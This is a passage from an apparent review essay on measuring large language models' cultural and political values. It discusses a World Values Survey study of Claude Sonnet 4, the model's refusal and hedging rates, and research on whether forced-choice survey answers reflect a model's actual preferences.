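A model can also give consistent answers that match no country's. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, each of 55 World Values Survey questions five times. The prompt told Claude to choose the option that best represented its view, without explanation. Anthropic trains Claude partly by having it evaluate and revise its own replies against a constitution, a written set of principles.

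Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and least with those of Libya and Pakistan. But on 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers, Claude's answer was outside the range of the 90 national averages. Pourdavood chose questions on which countries disagree, so this share would probably be lower for the whole survey. A model that always chooses endpoints will often be outside the range of national averages, as on the cultural map.

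The next table shows four of these questions, with Claude's normalised difference from the nearest and furthest countries.

| Question | Claude's answer | Range of national averages | Nearest country | Furthest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality justifiable (1–10) | 10 | 1.12–9.02 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Men make better leaders (4 = strongly disagree) | 4 | 1.73–3.69 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Death penalty justifiable (1–10) | 1 | 1.67–7.18 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
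| Incomes (1 = more equal, 10 = greater incentives) | 2 | 4.37–9.37 | 0.26 | 0.82 |

Claude was further from its nearest country on incomes than on the other three questions, although its answer on incomes was not at the end of the scale. The difference between the nearest and furthest countries was smaller on incomes (0.56) than on homosexuality (0.88). In these examples, the economic question has less cultural skew, consistent with the usual claim, but no country is close to the model on it.

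Claude refused in 14.9% of its replies, mainly on belief in God, heaven and hell, and on having neighbours with AIDS. When Pourdavood removed the survey instruction and sent only the questions, the rate rose to 44.4%. On the 33 questions that Claude answered both with and without the instruction, the answers were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.98. The instruction therefore seems to have had more effect on whether Claude answered than on what it answered. But without the instruction, Claude refused 22 questions every time, so its answers to those can't be compared.

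Pourdavood also rewrote each question as a request for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. Claude answered each request with no country stated and for each of 12 countries. It gave 715 replies in all and never refused. Claude Sonnet 4 then classified its own replies, and a human checker agreed with 39 of the 40 classifications checked. The last column below combines replies that gave competing views equal weight and replies that deferred to the user's own values or culture.

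| Domain | Clear recommendation | Several views, leaning to one | No position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and family | 80.2% | 16.5% | 3.3% |
| Tolerance of neighbours | 58.7% | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Political authority | 20.8% | 65.4% | 13.8% |
| Religion | 17.7% | 69.2% | 13.0% |
| Moral questions | 13.1% | 76.2% | 10.8% |
| Economy | 9.2% | 82.3% | 8.5% |

Claude hedged in only 8.8% of its advice, by the definition used here. How openly it took a side depended on the subject. It gave the fewest clear recommendations on economic questions, so hedging is not limited to religion and sex. Mentioning the user's country barely changed the advice.

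Pourdavood suggests that principles such as choosing the least discriminatory response push answers to the ends of scales. This is plausible but unproven, because the comparison includes only Claude models. The principles also come from a 2023 constitution, which *Living constitutions* (2026) describes as a set of short, rigid rules. The current constitution relies more on broad values and judgement, so newer Claude models may answer differently. In Wightman and colleagues' European test, Claude Opus 4.7 tended towards the middle of the scale.

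### What a forced answer is evidence of

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case against forced choice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They gave ten models the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements with no neutral option. Without extra pressure to choose, neither version of GPT-4 gave any usable answers. Of 100 unusable replies they read from across all the models, 95 mentioned the model's inability to have opinions, 63 argued both sides, and only six were refusals. They argue that if a model takes sides only under pressure, the side it takes is weak evidence of its values.

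Forced answers were also unstable. When Röttger and colleagues reworded the prompt, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when they asked for its "view".

Some later results are more favourable to forced choice. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to choose between two actions in a dilemma. When models could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons, they did so at least 48% of the time. Their remaining preferences matched their forced choices in the dilemmas much better than when neutral answers weren't allowed, with the correlation rising from about 0.2 to 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Forced choices thus seem to reflect a model's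 strong preferences but also to create apparent preferences where it has none. When models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, many did, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports a similar result in tests of social bias. When models could skip a question but answered anyway, their preferences were close to those they showed when forced to choose. A high rate of skipping was not a reliable sign that a model was unbiased. A model that usually declines to discuss homosexuality may therefore still lean strongly one way when it does answer.

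Models can also look more like people in short answers than in longer ones. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), none of 11 models differed significantly from human judgements on a rating scale, but nine did in free text, mostly by accepting restrictions more readily than people did.

How well a forced answer reflects what users receive depends on the topic. On gender roles, Claude chose the egalitarian end of the scale and gave clear recommendations in most of its advice, so the survey answer is a fair guide. On belief in God, Claude often declined to answer even in the survey. Forcing it to choose might show a real leaning, but few users would see that leaning.

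A developer may also want a model to hedge on religion, for example to avoid favouring one faith over another. In that case the hedge is the model's normal behaviour, and a researcher who treats it as missing data leaves out what most users would read. But a reply that gives belief and unbelief equal weight could seem fair to a Swede and disrespectful to a Jordanian, and the World Values Survey has no question that measures this difference.
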